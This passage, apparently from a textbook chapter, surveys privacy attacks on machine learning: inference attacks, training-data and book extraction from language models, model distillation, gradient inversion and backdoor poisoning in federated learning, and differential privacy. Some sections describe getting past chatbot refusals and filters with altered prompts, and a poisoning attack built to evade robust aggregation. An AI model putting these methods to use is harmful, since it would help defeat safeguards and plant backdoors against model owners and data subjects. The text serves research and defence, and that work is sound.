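| Training-data extraction | Training records that a generative model emits | The person described, or the copyright owner | Queries, sometimes with the start of the record |
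| Property inference | A fact about the dataset as a whole | A group or the data owner | Queries or the parameters, and similar data for comparison |
| Model extraction | The model's parameters or behaviour | The model owner | Queries |

The boundaries vary between papers. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, treat attribute inference as a partial form of model inversion. They also include attacks on people who merely use a model. If a service explains its predictions and somebody steals a customer's explanation report, the thief may be able to reconstruct what the customer entered. (Attackers who watch training can reconstruct records from the updates, a separate problem that arises in federated learning.)

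### Model inversion and the average face

In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input with the highest score for a chosen class k:

x* = arg max f_w(x)_k, over all inputs x.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can start from a grey picture and follow the gradient, as in an evasion attack but with no limit on how much the picture changes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) calls the result a representative sample, which may not resemble any single training record.

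A simple classifier might store the average picture of each class and score a new photograph by its closeness to each average. An attacker who uses inversion recovers the stored average, which is a blur matching no single patient if the class contains photographs of 1,000 lesions, but an exact copy of a patient's photograph if the class contains only that one.

Face recognition lies between these extremes. Each class is one person, so an average of 40 photographs shows what that person looks like, even though it matches none of them. An attacker who knew only the person's name loses them some privacy by obtaining this average, but has not recovered a training photograph. To demonstrate such recovery, the picture would have to contain something specific to one photograph, such as the background.

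### When a correct guess is a leak

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and tries each possible value for the missing part. One version of the attack picks

t* = arg max P(t | v) · f_w(v, t)_y,

where v stands for the known attributes, t for a candidate value and y for the known outcome. The first factor is how common t is among people like this one, and the attacker can estimate it without the model.

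In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to infer patients' genetic markers. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain background carry a gene variant, and that the model gives one such patient's actual dose a probability of 0.6 with the variant and 0.2 without it. The attacker multiplies these probabilities by 30% and 70%, the shares of patients with and without the variant, and gets 0.18 and 0.14. The attacker therefore guesses that the patient has the variant, with a 56% chance of being right. But the variant affects the dose of anyone who carries it, so a model trained only on other patients would probably have led to the same guess.

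Shokri and colleagues' distinction between a leak and general knowledge applies here too. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a smoker, Mr. S. Researchers discovered that smoking causes cancer before he was born, so the discovery did not violate his privacy, even though it reveals that his risk is higher. If such discoveries counted as violations, all of science would be an attack on privacy.

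A correct guess is therefore evidence of leakage only if it beats the best guess possible without the person's record:

leakage = P(correct guess, model trained with the record) − P(correct guess, without the record).

The second term is the baseline, and a weak baseline makes harmless data look dangerous. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing about any individual. Fredrikson and colleagues compared their guesses with the overall frequency of each genetic marker and found a 22% improvement. They also ran the attack on patients outside the training set, and Francis notes that the improvement shrinks to 3% when those patients are used as the baseline.

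Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that several attacks did little or no better than imputation. Imputation fills gaps in a record from general patterns in similar data, without access to the model. On Texas hospital records, it predicted a patient's ethnicity with 72% accuracy, no better than always naming the most common group. The best attack that queried the model reached 74%, and others scored below 72%.

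They still consider attribute inference a risk, because an attacker may not know the general patterns. In a second experiment, the attacker picked the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With only 50 similar records to learn from, imputation was right for 24 of the 100, while an attack that also read the model's internal activity was right for 50. Most of this gain came from what the model had learned about the population, so neither removing the most exposed patients from the training data nor differentially private training prevented it.

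Jayaraman and Evans, following an argument by Graham Cormode, count this as a privacy risk even for people who were never in the data, whereas Bun and colleagues would call it science. The two positions address different questions. If the hospitals want to promise patients that taking part will not expose them, the right comparison is with and without the patient's record. They should also ask what strangers could infer using the model if they are deciding whether to release it at all.

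*A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes of Reddit users from their posts, with 84% accuracy on its first guess. This kind of inference does not require the users' data to have been in the training set, so protecting the training data would not prevent it.

### Property inference

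Property inference also concerns general patterns, but in one particular dataset. Suppose an attacker has a lesion classifier whose training photographs were 10% malignant, while the hospitals' were 30% malignant. If both classifiers are ideal and the datasets differ in no other way, Bayes' rule makes the hospitals' odds of malignancy higher on every photograph by a factor of

(0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9) ≈ 3.9.

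The attacker's classifier gives a lesion a 20% chance of being malignant, while the hospitals' classifier gives the same lesion 49%. The attacker can use this difference to work out that 30% of the lesions in the hospitals' training data are malignant.

Real classifiers differ in many other ways, so attackers usually adapt the shadow-model attack by training the shadow models on datasets with and without the property. Removing one patient would hardly change the result, so the attack does not expose any individual's record, but it may still harm a group or the data owner. For example, the share of a hospital's surgical patients who developed an infection is a fact about that hospital, not a general truth such as that smoking causes cancer, and the hospital may have good reasons to keep it secret.

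### Reconstruction from statistics

The theory of reconstruction began with databases. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database in which each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1. The attacker repeatedly asks how many people in a random group have a 1, and the database's owner adds a small error to every answer. The attacker then looks for an assignment of zeros and ones that fits all the answers.

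Suppose there are 10,000 people and an assignment is wrong about 2,500 of them. In a random group of about half the people, the assignment's total will typically differ from the true total by about 25, or by more if its mistakes are mostly in the same direction. If the owner's answers are never off by more than 5, a single group will usually rule out this assignment. Ten thousand groups are more than enough to rule out every assignment that is wrong about at least 2,500 people. In general, errors in the answers do not protect the database if they are much smaller than √n, which is 100 here.

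*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* credits this result with leading directly to the definition of differential privacy. The baseline is guessing 0 or 1 at random, which is right half the time.

Baselines are harder to set for real data. In 2019 John Abowd of the US Census Bureau reported an attack on the published tables of the 2010 census that correctly reconstructed 46% of the population's records and re-identified 17% of the population. Two years later, Ruggles and Van Riper found that randomly assigning attributes from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. Francis showed in 2022 that guessing the majority race or ethnicity of each census block was more accurate for that attribute than the Bureau's attack.

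The later comparisons suggest that Bun and colleagues overstated the risk in 2021, when they wrote that the 2010 protection was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. But the Bureau's revised analysis in 2023 found a smaller group at risk. It predicted race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or more than 900,000 people, all of them outside the majority in their block.

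### Training text in a model's output

Generative models can reproduce their training records. Researchers first demonstrated this by planting canaries in the training data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 passages of ordinary web text from GPT-2, an early language model. They generated a lot of text, picked out passages that looked memorized and searched for them online.

The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The probability that it does so is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

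p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_50.

Even if each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%, so a high p is strong evidence of memorisation. The test assumes that the attacker already has the first half of the passage, which someone looking for a stranger's medical notes may not have.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, dropped that assumption. ChatGPT at first appeared to emit almost no training data. The researchers then found a prompting method that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and emit training text 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of web text. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tested. Language models can also memorise data other than prose. *Training-Data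 Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports recovering long natural DNA sequences from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel when given only the opening words.

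Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening of a book and asked the model to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers tried many randomly altered versions of the request. The table shows the best run on the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

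| Model | Altered requests tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them, and all four models now have successors. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, although further attempts with later chapters recovered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four of the thirteen older books tested almost completely, including two still in copyright. Most other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

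These results show that a model can store very long texts, but famous novels are an extreme case because many copies and quotations of them are online. A model is much less likely to reproduce a medical note word for word if the note appears only once in the training data.

### Matches that are not extraction

A model can also produce a training passage because the passage is predictable or because the prompt reveals it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each passage with similar passages that were not in the training data. The calculation is the same as for canaries. If only four of 999 comparison passages score at least as high as the training passage, the chance of it ranking this high without memorisation is at most 5/1,000.

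OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data and about 1.84% of unseen Wikipedia passages. Roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

The comparison also exposes faulty methods. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a given sentence, and treated success as proof of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by a basketball player from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Conversely, a model can memorise a passage that nobody could ever obtain by sampling. Llama 3.1 70B gave some book passages probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, which was still high enough to show memorisation.

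Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books, generated 100 versions of each excerpt, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

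Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the other book studies described here, rejected the 85–90% figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The figure counts any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supply names, events and their order, so a capable model could produce five-word matches without memorising anything. Liu and colleagues did not run the full procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise this way. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

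Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports much of this criticism. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, 76.6% of the matched words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. But the long runs are real evidence that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text, though far less of it than the headline figure suggests. One exceeded 460 words, and runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. Fine-tuning is also an impractical way to steal a book, since the attacker needs the book to write the summaries, and Cooper put the cost for GPT-4o alone at more than $11,000.

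### Copying a model

In model extraction, the attacker wants the model itself. A linear model with d features computes

f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b,

so it has d + 1 parameters. If a service returns exact scores, d + 1 suitable queries reveal them all. The attacker first sends an input of zeros, which returns b. An input with a 1 for the first feature and zeros elsewhere then returns w_1 + b, and so on.

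Suppose a model with three features returns −2 when every feature is 0, then 1, −1.5 and 0 when each feature in turn is set to 1 and the others to 0. The attacker concludes that b = −2 and that the weights are 3, 0.5 and 2. After four queries, the copy matches the original on every input. For a model with d features, any d + 1 inputs work if the resulting equations are independent. If the service returns a probability p from a logistic model, ln(p / (1 − p)) converts it to the score. Running the model under encryption would not stop this, because the customer still receives the exact answer.

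Explanations make the attack even easier. If the service also returns the gradient with respect to the input, a single query reveals all the weights of a linear model. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, where it took 10 gradient queries to make a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels.

Attackers usually copy a large network by sending it many inputs and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. They rarely recover the network's exact parameters. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it against the owner's terms.

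In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of carrying out such attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The queries concentrated on coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

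Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying data or measure how much the rival models gained. Its interest also goes beyond lost sales, since it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and ordinary industry practice.

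### Deduplication, filters, limits and coarser answers

Removing repeated texts before training, known as deduplication, should reduce memorisation because models memorise repeated text more readily, but the evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues compared ordinary and deduplicated versions of Pythia. At 6.9 billion parameters, memorised text made up 0.548% of the ordinary version's output and 0.596% of the deduplicated version's. One likely reason is that both versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated one went over its smaller dataset more often. Deduplication can also miss quotations and slightly altered copies. Yash More (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, found that combining results from several prompts, model sizes and training stages extracted up to twice as much, and that deduplication did not remove this advantage.

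Output filters and refusals act after the model has memorised the text. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini's filter sometimes returned empty answers, but changes to the settings and the request largely got round it. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B readily emitted book text before its training as an assistant and hardly any afterwards, but fine-tuning restored most of it because the text was still in the weights. Filters offer no protection once somebody can download the weights. They can also leak information, because if a filter blocks only passages from the training data, an attacker can infer from a blocked answer that the passage was in that data.

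Query limits help only when an attack needs many queries. A limit of 100 a day would not protect a linear model with 30 features, which an attacker can copy with 31 queries. Distilling a large language model takes far more queries, but attackers can spread them across accounts, and Anthropic's figures imply only about 700 exchanges per account. A per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop this, so Anthropic also looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts.

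Coarser outputs force the attacker to make more queries. If the hospitals' service rounds a probability of 0.924 to 0.92, the attacker knows only that the score lies between 2.38 and 2.51. If a linear model returns only "benign" or "malignant", the attacker can search along a line between a benign and a malignant input, halving the interval with each query. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the line's length. Thirty such points determine the boundary of a model with 30 features, so the attack takes about 600 queries instead of 31. The attacker can then predict every label the model would return, but not the scale of its scores. A chatbot's provider cannot make its answers coarser in this way, because customers pay for the full text.

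### Is model extraction a privacy attack?

Oksuz and colleagues say that, strictly, model extraction targets the model's confidentiality rather than anyone's privacy. They include it in their survey partly because researchers usually study it alongside privacy attacks, and partly because a stolen copy can help with those attacks. The attacker can query the copy without limits or monitoring and use it to prepare membership inference or model inversion.

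How much a copy reveals about the training data depends on the model. A support vector machine with a nonlinear boundary stores some of its training records in its parameters, so an exact copy of one trained on patient data contains some patients' records. A copy distilled from the original model's answers to unrelated questions may contain none of the original training records.

The two kinds of secrecy can also conflict. If the hospitals publish their classifier's weights, nobody needs to steal the model, but attacks on their patients' privacy become easier.

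## Leaks and poisoning in federated learning

Federated learning keeps the photographs inside the three hospitals, but each hospital sends out numbers computed from them. Whoever runs the server that receives these numbers may be able to reconstruct the photographs, and a dishonest hospital can send numbers that poison the shared model.

### One training round

The hospitals first agree on an architecture and the server sets the initial parameters. Each round then has four steps:

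1. The server sends the current parameters w to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains this model on its own photographs.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which is either a gradient or the change in its parameters.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.

In the simplest version, each hospital computes one gradient on one batch of photographs, and the server sets

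w ← w − η (g_A + g_B + g_C) / 3,

where g_A is the gradient from hospital A. In federated averaging, the usual version in practice, each hospital takes many training steps before it reports the total change in its parameters, which saves communication.

### How an update can contain the data

A fully connected layer is one in which every neuron receives every input. One neuron in it computes z = w·x + b and passes z on if it is positive. For a single record x that activates the neuron, the chain rule gives

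∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂z) x and ∂ℓ/∂b = ∂ℓ/∂z.

The weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by the bias gradient. Suppose hospital A trains on one patient's record of three values and sends a weight gradient of (0.6, −0.2, 1.0) and a bias gradient of 0.2. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the patient's exact record, (3, −1, 5).

A larger batch mixes the records. If the batch also contains the record (1, 3, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.3, that record adds (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) to the weight gradient. The server now receives (0.9, 0.7, 1.3) and 0.5, and the division gives (1.8, 1.4, 2.6). This is 40% of one patient and 60% of the other, and it describes neither. (Averaging over the batch instead of adding changes nothing, because the factor cancels.)

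Taking several local steps obscures the data further, because each step changes the parameters that the next gradient depends on, and the server receives only the total change. Image classifiers are also harder to attack this way because their fully connected layers usually come last. Dividing the gradients there recovers the network's internal representation of a photograph rather than the photograph itself.

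### Searching for a matching picture

A server that cannot solve for the input can search for it. In optimisation-based gradient inversion, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, the server starts with a random picture, computes the gradient that this picture would produce, and adjusts the picture to bring its gradient closer to the one the hospital sent:

x* = arg min d(∇_w ℓ(x), g) + λR(x), over all pictures x.

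Here g is the hospital's gradient, d measures the difference between two gradients, R penalises unnatural pictures, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues obtained better and larger pictures by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

The search gets harder with larger batches because many different sets of pictures can produce nearly the same average gradient. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error. One term of this limit grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from 16 photographs to 64 doubles that term. The proof assumes the search has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks do not guarantee, but the error also grew with batch size in their experiments. They also found that federated averaging with several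 local steps resists this kind of attack without added defences.

### When the server follows the protocol

Researchers have disputed for years how much a semi-honest server can recover. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) instead gave the attacker nearly every advantage short of altering the model, usually including one picture per update, one local step and known labels, and tested which attacks still failed on modern image models.

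They also strengthened the attack. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values by their mean and variance in the current batch. The network keeps running averages of both, typically nine parts old value to one part new, and the client may send these back with its update. If the server sent out a running mean of 2.0 and receives 2.1, it can work out the mean of the client's batch:

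10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0.

The search can then favour pictures that produce this mean.

Even so, only one of five standard ImageNet architectures, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second picture to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors resisted the attack completely under normal training. Small design choices made a large difference. For example, with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet18 that normalises values before each convolution leaked, but one of the same size that normalises them afterwards did not.

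A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. To test for this, Valadi and colleagues started the search from the true picture with noise added. For three architectures adapted to CIFAR-10, the result was only as good as the starting point, which suggests that the gradient supplied little usable information.

These results do not show that the hospitals' own classifier is safe. Each setting used a single target picture, and the attacker did not have a generative model trained on similar pictures. Such a model can make inversion considerably stronger. Valadi and colleagues also warn that their conclusions do not cover the small networks and low-resolution images common in medical imaging, because these resemble the set-ups that leaked.

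In 2023 the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed a pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose sensitive information in the model weights, and the project ended without an extension. The project used tables of patient data, and the image experiments provide little evidence about this kind of data.

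### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can make the division work for large batches by choosing parameters that separate the records. For example, it can give two neurons the same weights, chosen so that both respond only to the second value in a record. It then sets their biases so that the first neuron is active when this value exceeds −2 and the second when it exceeds 0. In the batch above, (1, 3, 1) activates both neurons, but (3, −1, 5) activates only the first. If the neurons also have identical outgoing weights, a record contributes the same amount to each neuron it activates.

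| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron with threshold −2 | (0.9, 0.7, 1.3) | 0.5 |
| Neuron with threshold 0 | (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| Difference | (0.6, −0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 |

Dividing the differences gives (3, −1, 5) again. With hundreds of neurons, the server can isolate hundreds of records, as long as no two of them fall between the same pair of thresholds.

Early versions of this attack inserted a fully connected layer at the front of the network, which clients would notice because they had agreed on the architecture. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fully connected layer that the network already has and changes only the weights. In an image classifier, the server then has to reconstruct the photograph from the network's internal values. To do this, the server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the later ones pass their input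 through. It then looks for the image with the fewest frequency components that would explain the internal values. This works because a few frequency components capture most of a typical photograph.

They tested the attack on a four-layer convolutional network, using several datasets, including the HAM10000 skin-lesion images. The table shows the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the error falls. At 15 decibels, a typical colour value is off by about 45 on a scale of 0 to 255, and at 40 decibels by about 2.5.

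| Lesion images in the batch | Best earlier attack | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.3 dB | 120.9 dB |
| 64 | 22.2 dB | 70.0 dB |
| 256 | 15.0 dB | 37.7 dB |

An average of 37.7 decibels probably combines near-perfect copies with failures, because the attack can exceed 100 decibels on a single picture. The share of pictures recovered depends on the number of neurons. Under Gong and colleagues' formula, a server with two layers of 1,024 neurons should recover more than 80% of a batch of 384 pictures.

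An attacker can see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, but can't see whether a row of blood values mixes two patients. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) detect such mixtures by having the server repeat the attack with new thresholds and new weights in the last layer. The new weights change the proportions of any mixture, so an estimate that combines several patients changes between rounds, while a single patient's record stays the same.

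They tested this on records of people's incomes with a three-layer, fully connected network. The server recovered all 2,048 records in a client's dataset within 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. The client had computed each gradient on the whole dataset at once, so even a batch of 2,048 gave no protection. The attack assumes that clients train on whatever parameters they receive without checking them.

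### Whether the hospitals would notice

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, developed checks that a client can run without changing the protocol. One looks for structure that ordinary training hardly ever produces, such as neurons with nearly identical weights or biases in perfect order. Others compare the new model with the client's own from its last round. A sudden jump in the loss or a collapse of the gradients suggests the server has tampered with the model.

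They simulated four published attacks with 10 and 100 clients, batches of 64 or 100, and four architectures: ResNet18, ResNet34, LeNet5 and a small convolutional network. The checks caught every attack. In most settings they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest rounds, but with ResNet18, CIFAR-10 and 10 clients, the rate reached 33.9%. More cautious thresholds lowered it to 4.1% and still caught nearly every attack. At that rate, each client would still have about eight false alarms over 200 rounds.

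Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, go further and argue that such attacks cannot be both effective and stealthy. Their hardest case is SEER, a 2024 attack that finds its alterations by training instead of setting weights by hand, which avoids obvious patterns. SEER can isolate one picture from a batch of 512, but it depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks no longer use. It also depends on clients taking a single training step, because further training overwrites the alterations. Wang and Li's own check takes less than a second, but their table of detection results covers only one attack on ResNet18.

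Both 2026 attacks give many neurons in a layer identical weights, so the structure check would probably catch them in their published form. But Carletti and colleagues mainly tested attacks that were not designed to evade their checks, and many defences against evasion attacks passed tests of that kind before an adaptive attack broke them. SEER's inventors had already built it to pass an earlier check for one record dominating the gradient. A server operator who knew about the new checks might, for example, add small random differences to the identical weights, and the hospitals could not then use the published detection rates to predict how their checks would perform.

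### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. In one common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. A and B share the mask 4, A and C share 3, and B and C share 1.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
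|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +4, +3 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −4, −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −3, +1 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 2 and −1, and the masks cancel in the sum. A real update needs a mask for every parameter. The hospitals draw the masks from a huge range where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a single masked value reveals nothing. If a hospital drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols include a way to remove the leftover masks.

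The sum still carries some information. If A and B collude with the server, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 12 and learn C's update. A malicious server can also keep the updates apart by sending each client a different model. In a test with 10 clients, Gong and colleagues gave each client its own small set of active filters and set the rest to zero. Each client's gradients then fell where the others sent zeros, so adding them did not mix them. The attack averaged 53.7 decibels on a combined batch of 320 pictures. The hospitals could block this version by comparing fingerprints of the models they received.

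Secure aggregation also protects a dishonest hospital. If C sends 100 instead of 1, the server receives 98 instead of −1. When the masks come from a huge range, both numbers look equally random. The total rises from 12 to 111 and the average from 4 to 37. The server's operator may suspect a problem but cannot tell which hospital caused it.

### Poisoned updates and robust averages

Hospital C can poison the model without altering any photographs, because it can write the update itself. For instance, it might train a backdoor into its local copy and scale up the resulting change so that the backdoor remains after averaging.

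A server that sees the individual updates can limit the influence of outliers by replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule, such as the median. Two other such rules are the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, and Krum, which selects an update that lies close to many others. If two honest clients send updates of 4 and 7 and an attacker sends 100, the mean is 37 and the median is 7. The attack still has an effect, because the median of the honest updates alone is 5.5.

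These rules assume that poisoned updates look unusual. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents CHAMP, an adaptive attack that violates this assumption. The malicious client trains its update both to plant a backdoor and to resemble honest updates. After each round, it uses a method borrowed from membership inference to test whether the new shared model responds to the trigger. A weak response suggests that the server filtered out the last update, so the client focuses more on resembling honest updates. If the response is strong, the client focuses more on the backdoor.

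The attacker needs to see only the shared model, which the server sends to every client, and does not need to know which aggregation rule the server uses. CHAMP raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 47.07% against nine robust aggregation rules on two datasets. Malicious updates are easier to disguise when honest clients' data varies. If one hospital treats mostly older patients, its updates will legitimately differ from the others', and a rule strict enough to exclude every unusual update would exclude that hospital too.

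Robust aggregation is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that many robust aggregation rules sort or compare values. If the values are hidden, the computation must follow the same path whatever they are, because a path that depended on them would reveal them. It therefore always takes as many steps as the worst case. The paper's protocol lets outsiders verify that the server filtered the updates as promised, but the server sees every update.

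### Checking an update without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With input validation, each hospital proves that its hidden update is within agreed bounds, such as −10 to 10. Hospital C cannot produce a valid proof for 100, so the server can reject its contribution while learning only that A's and B's updates are within the bounds. For a real update, the bound applies to the largest entry or to the overall size, as in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits used for evasion.

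Some protocols of this kind abort the whole aggregation when they detect cheating, so a dishonest client can easily block it. A version of ACORN (Bell et al., 2023) removes the cheater and continues, but it needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for each sum with 1,000 clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) does the same in 3 rounds, however many clients take part. Its clients do about 1.6 times as much computing as ACORN's, but the whole sum takes as little as a ninth of the time because the server spends less time waiting for replies.

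Armadillo's privacy proof assumes a semi-honest server that may collude with some of the clients, so it does not cover a server that sends out altered models. Its tested settings also assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt, whereas one dishonest hospital out of three would be 33%.

Ma and colleagues state that, even with the guarantee, malicious clients can still send false values within the allowed range. The range must allow B's honest update of 7, so C can send 10 instead of 1, which raises the total from 12 to 21, and can repeat this every round. A bound on size also does not restrict an update's direction, and CHAMP's attacker deliberately keeps its updates to an ordinary size. A proof about the numbers in an update cannot show that they came from real photographs.

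### How much poisoning matters in practice

In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoning attacks under conditions closer to those of working federated systems. Several attacks that had seemed highly effective did much less damage, according to Valadi and colleagues. Shejwalkar's team focused on attacks that lower overall accuracy, and found that even simple defences worked well against them.

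CHAMP is compatible with this, since it plants a backdoor while leaving ordinary accuracy high. Its results come from simulations on two datasets. Together, the two studies suggest that general sabotage of a large federated system is difficult, but that a stealthy, targeted attack by a client that adapts to the defence remains a danger. Neither study establishes how often real participants attempt either kind of attack.

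The number of clients matters at least as much as the type of attack. If every update has to lie between −10 and 10, one client among 1,000 can move the average by at most 20/1,000, or 0.02, while one hospital among three can move it by up to 20/3, or about 6.7. Reassuring results from networks of thousands of phones therefore do not carry over to the hospitals.

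## Differential privacy as a limit on inference

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update, but the finished classifier depends on every photograph, so a clinic that queries it can still run a membership attack. Differential privacy limits what the classifier can reveal about any one record by adding randomness to training, so that an attacker cannot reliably tell whether a detail of the model came from a patient's photograph or from chance.

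### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In the add/remove version, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. In the replace-one version, both have the same size and one record has different contents. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

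The probabilities come only from the random choices made in training. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one patient's participation can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0. A positive δ allows for rare failures. A hospital that published each record with probability δ, and nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

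The guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows, and nothing anyone later computes from the model can weaken it unless they go back to the data. The privacy losses from separate analyses of the same records add up, so two analyses with ε = 1 together satisfy ε = 2.

### The bound on membership inference

Let D contain a patient's photograph, let D′ be the same dataset without it, and let S be all the models for which an attack answers "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate (FPR), and the definition becomes

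TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Swapping D and D′ and considering the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which matters when ε is large. The table uses the lower of the two limits, with δ close to zero.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
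| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

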